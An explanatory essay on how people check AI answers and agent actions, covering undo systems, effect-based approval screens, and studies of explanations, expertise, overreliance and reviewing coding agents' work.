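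YoloFS, a research system, lets an agent work on files but holds back its changes. At the end, the user sees a list of files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and keeps or discards the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as without it and interrupted people less. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight and left changes for the user to reject in the other three. These results don't show how often people would spot a harmful change in the list.

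Holding back changes can't help once information has left the computer, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can restore the earlier state exactly, compensate for the effect, recover only with difficulty, or do nothing. According to the paper, an agent needs more than an undo command before it should act alone. It also needs a copy of the earlier state, permission to restore it, and a way to do so without destroying later work. *Task-State Governance* (2026) applies this to the undo screen by marking effects that the system can't reverse automatically.

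### One email, shown three ways

Suppose the parent asks the agent to tell some friends when the family will be at the aquarium, and to share nothing else from the family calendar. The agent drafts an email and asks for approval. Here are three invented versions of that approval request.

| Form | What the parent sees |
|---|---|
| Raw command | `send_email(to="saturday-group", body="See attached", attach="june.pdf")` |
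| One-sentence description | Send the aquarium plans to your friends. |
| Statement of effects | This sends your full June calendar to 14 people. It includes two doctor's appointments. You asked to share only the time of the aquarium visit. You can cancel for 30 seconds after approving. After that, you can't recall the email. |

The command is accurate, but the parent would have to know who is in the group and what the file contains. The description is easier to read, but it would read the same if the email gave only the time of the visit. The parent can see the conflict in the statement of effects by comparing two sentences.

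The 30-second delay lets the parent undo the approval before anything leaves the outbox. A later message asking everyone to delete the calendar would only limit the damage. Yan suggests using a similar countdown for reversible actions, instead of stopping the agent to ask for approval, but hasn't tested it.

Software should take these facts from the email, not from the agent's account of it. It can count the recipients and copy the parent's instruction word for word. Finding the doctor's appointments probably takes a model, which could miss one, so the statement should link to the attachment. If the agent changes the file or the recipients after the parent approves, it should have to ask again.

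## How do expertise and attention change what helps?

Explanations help most when readers know enough about the subject to test them. In an experiment with skin images, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, while wrong advice barely affected doctors' accuracy. But many people don't read explanations closely, and designs that make them think first have had mixed results.

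### Do people read explanations at all?

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare ways of presenting explanations, but found that many participants had barely looked at them. The 283 people whose data they analysed each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants looked at data such as grades and tuition debts, made a first prediction, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 73% of the time, and then made a final prediction. Most were also given an explanation of which facts had counted towards the suggestion, as highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

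Half of the final choices took less than six seconds. The researchers also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people given this test failed it. The test probably overstates how careless people were, because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them.

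Reading only the surprising explanations saves effort, but it misses any mistake that the person and the AI both make. It also works only for people who already have an opinion. A parent who asks an agent to do the aquarium sum has no estimate of their own, so a saving of $85 is unlikely to surprise them.

In a study by Spillner and colleagues, when the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.36. People spent about four times as long on suggestions with a text explanation as on suggestions alone, but the extra time didn't make everyone better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw the text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. The researchers didn't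 test this difference statistically.

Experience with AI doesn't always make people better at checking its work. In the coding experiment with hidden faults, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often gave agents multistep tasks were no more likely to fix the faults than those who did so less often.

### How people question answers in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people respond to AI answers when no researcher has set them a task. They collected 489,283 pairs of an AI's answer and the user's next message, and classified the messages with a language model. In 368,644 pairs, the user was replying to something that could be right or wrong. Users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these replies. In the rest, they continued without any visible check, although some may have checked elsewhere.

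A small share of conversations contained much of the questioning. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations made up 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. Technical mistakes may be easier to notice, because a bad repair leaves the device broken.

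About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3% contained a web address. Some of this gap arose because the software that searched for appeals to authority produced many false matches, and the saved conversations were missing some sources that users saw. After a rough correction for false matches, appeals to authority still outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1.

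Users questioned answers somewhat more often when the answers appealed to an authority or suggested checking. The wording may not have caused this, because answers may be more cautious and users more sceptical when a topic is disputed.

A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" is checking a claim with the system that made it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot that gave them planted falsehoods. Some of those who relied on it too much hesitated over a false claim and asked a follow-up question, but then accepted the claim. People who relied on the chatbot heavily also tended to skip the task instructions and paste in whole sections, while those who relied on it less read the task first and edited what they pasted.

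### Doctors and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared how lay people and doctors use the same kinds of explanation. In the first experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 skin photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

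Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 83.3% of the time. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
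|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. At these rates, written explanations lead to more correct answers than the prediction alone if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But that threshold gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the displays, although the written explanation did significantly more harm than the prediction alone when the AI was wrong (p = 0.035).

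In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of many different skin conditions and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy.

This is only weak evidence that doctors catch the AI's mistakes. Without help, the doctors were right just 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. They also passed over a lot of good advice. Even with help, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more convincing, since the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

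Written explanations helped the doctors least. They raised accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.268). Similarly, people in Palod and colleagues' experiment who already knew how to solve a problem did best without an explanation. The doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without any help from the AI (a correlation of 0.49, up from 0.08), which may be another benefit of these explanations.

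### Something to test or something to believe

In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the written explanation pointed out that one half of the mole didn't match the other. A lay person could look at the photograph, see that the mole was uneven and feel that they had checked the diagnosis. But a doctor who knows that some harmless moles are uneven too can ask whether the unevenness is enough to suggest cancer.

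Orson Xu, the study's lead author, gives a similar account to Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. He says that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and compares the explanation with their training, while a non-expert can use the same explanation to form an opinion. An expert can therefore take a bad explanation as a warning, while a lay reader may not be able to tell it from a good one.

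People can also follow an AI without being persuaded by its reasons. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) tested AI advice on health claims and found that advice with a bad explanation changed people's beliefs about as much as advice with no explanation. Plausible explanations changed beliefs more, but the quality of the explanation mattered much less than whether people got AI advice at all.

Experts are in the same position as lay people when they work outside their own field. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, 12 of them from one company. The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, planned the work with it and reviewed the results, but rarely watched it work or read its reasoning. To save time when reviewing, they used four shortcuts:

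- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did;
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was right;
- skimming the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd;
- trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Reading every line of code offers little protection to someone who can't recognize a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another, asked to judge code that used an unfamiliar library, described their reaction as "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Some developers were also reassured when two agents agreed, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

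Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are. The developers were also experienced and mostly gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to review than the purchases or long reports a layperson might delegate.

### Finishing the work without understanding it

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 data scientists, software engineers, designers and product managers a task on which agents tend to produce convincing but wrong results. They had 30 minutes to use a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants needed a substitute for that information.

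Without guidance, the agent made up a substitute label for who left from some of the data, then used the same data to predict that label. Suppose it counts anyone with less than five hours of meetings a week as a leaver. A model given everyone's meeting hours will predict this label almost perfectly, but it will have learned nothing about who actually leaves.

Fifteen people each built a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people noticed it, although four had rated their own skills highly enough to count as experts. Only two people recognised or deliberately avoided the flaw, and both were data scientists.

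People who delegated more finished more of the task but understood less of what they had made. Those who understood the work well completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others. Two designers handed in complete work but couldn't answer any of the questions about it. According to the paper, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence is thin. Validity scores averaged 52% for people who let the agent build the model and 62% for those who steered that work themselves, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few people.

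Experts scored 51% on understanding and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had given the work to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result. People who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their work at the end, even though their work was no better.

Two novices asked agents to check the agents' work, but neither found the flaw this way. Another novice admitted that they couldn't "really pick out issues" but kept reading. In a separate exercise without AI, participants looked for errors in a finished analysis. Most caught an error stated in the text, but nobody noticed that the text discussed a negative relationship when the numbers showed almost none. This suggests that people need help comparing claims with evidence, even when both are on the page.

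### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs try to make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but people liked them less.

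Xu and colleagues tested whether the order of decisions matters with newer explanations, including those from GPT-4V. Some people made a diagnosis alone and then reconsidered it with the AI's help. Others saw the AI's suggestion first and then reconsidered after it was hidden. The order did not affect final accuracy for lay people or doctors.

Whether the AI went first may have affected how much people deferred to it. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. Among lay people, the share of deferential people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI went first, though this wasn't significant after adjusting for other differences. Among doctors with written explanations, it was 19 points higher. The measure is crude, because someone who ignored the AI but didn't know the right diagnosis would also count as deferential.

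Final accuracy was the same whether the clinicians or the AI went first, so the evidence for letting clinicians decide first is not as "clear" as Xu and colleagues say. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, says that doctors became noticeably more deferential when the AI went first. But deciding first may make people stubborn. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to switch, and that they kept it about half the time when it was wrong and the AI was right.

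Deciding first also makes little sense if the person has to do the agent's work, but a rough guess might be enough. Before seeing the $85 figure, the parent could spend thirty seconds, worth 25 cents, noting who needs a ticket and about how much they expect to save. If the agent had charged for the toddler, the parent could compare its answer with that guess. None of these studies tested such a guess with an agent.

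Liu and colleagues list other remedies researchers have tried, such as changing the speed of the interaction and giving advice only when people ask for it. They warn that cognitive forcing takes mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice. A delay gives experts time to think of objections, but it may not help people who don't know what to look for.

An agent could also ask a question instead of stating an assumption. "Does your two-year-old need a ticket?" makes the parent think about the answer, while "I counted three paying visitors" is easy to skim past. But making people work something out doesn't always improve their decisions, as Bo and colleagues found when they showed people an AI's reasoning and left them to draw the conclusion.

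Questions to the user probably work best when they ask for something the person already knows. A designer is unlikely to learn data science by asking an agent questions for half an hour. One designer in Ma and colleagues' study spent the whole session asking the agent about concepts, built almost nothing and couldn't recall the details afterwards.

### Matching the explanation to the person

Products could adapt to their users' expertise, which Ma and colleagues suggest an agent could infer from how someone works with it. Asking people directly may not be enough, because seven of the 12 novices in their study were less involved in the work than they had said they would be. Xu and colleagues suggest showing lay people similar images to encourage comparison, but in their experiment, similar images did more harm than the prediction alone when the AI was wrong.

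A simpler approach is to find out which parts of the answer the person is able to check, and show evidence for those.

| What the person can do | What to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall facts about their own life | The assumption, as a question | "Are both adults going on all four visits?" |
| Compare two short pieces of text | The claim beside the passage it came from | A pass price next to the sentence that says whom the pass covers |
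| Recognise a wrong result | A small case with an obvious answer | A $50 charge and a $50 refund, which should leave a total of zero |
| None of these | What an expert needs to check, and where to find one | A suspicious mole, with questions to ask a doctor |

Time and stakes determine how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a shop owner who doesn't know statistics has an agent analyse sales data, with a 20% chance of a serious mistake. Reading the method would take half an hour of the owner's time, worth $15, and would have only a 5% chance of exposing a mistake if there is one. By the earlier model, this is worth doing only if the mistake would cost more than $1,500. Hiring a statistician who charges $100 and has a 50% chance of finding the mistake is worthwhile once it would cost more than $1,000. These figures are invented, but they show that hiring help can be justified at lower stakes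 than reading the method alone, so a longer explanation can be the wrong thing to offer a novice when a lot is at stake.

With health questions, the next step is often to see a doctor. In Columbia DBMI's article, Xu says a health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. It should help patients arrive at an appointment with what they noticed, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask, rather than with a diagnosis the doctor may have to talk them out of.
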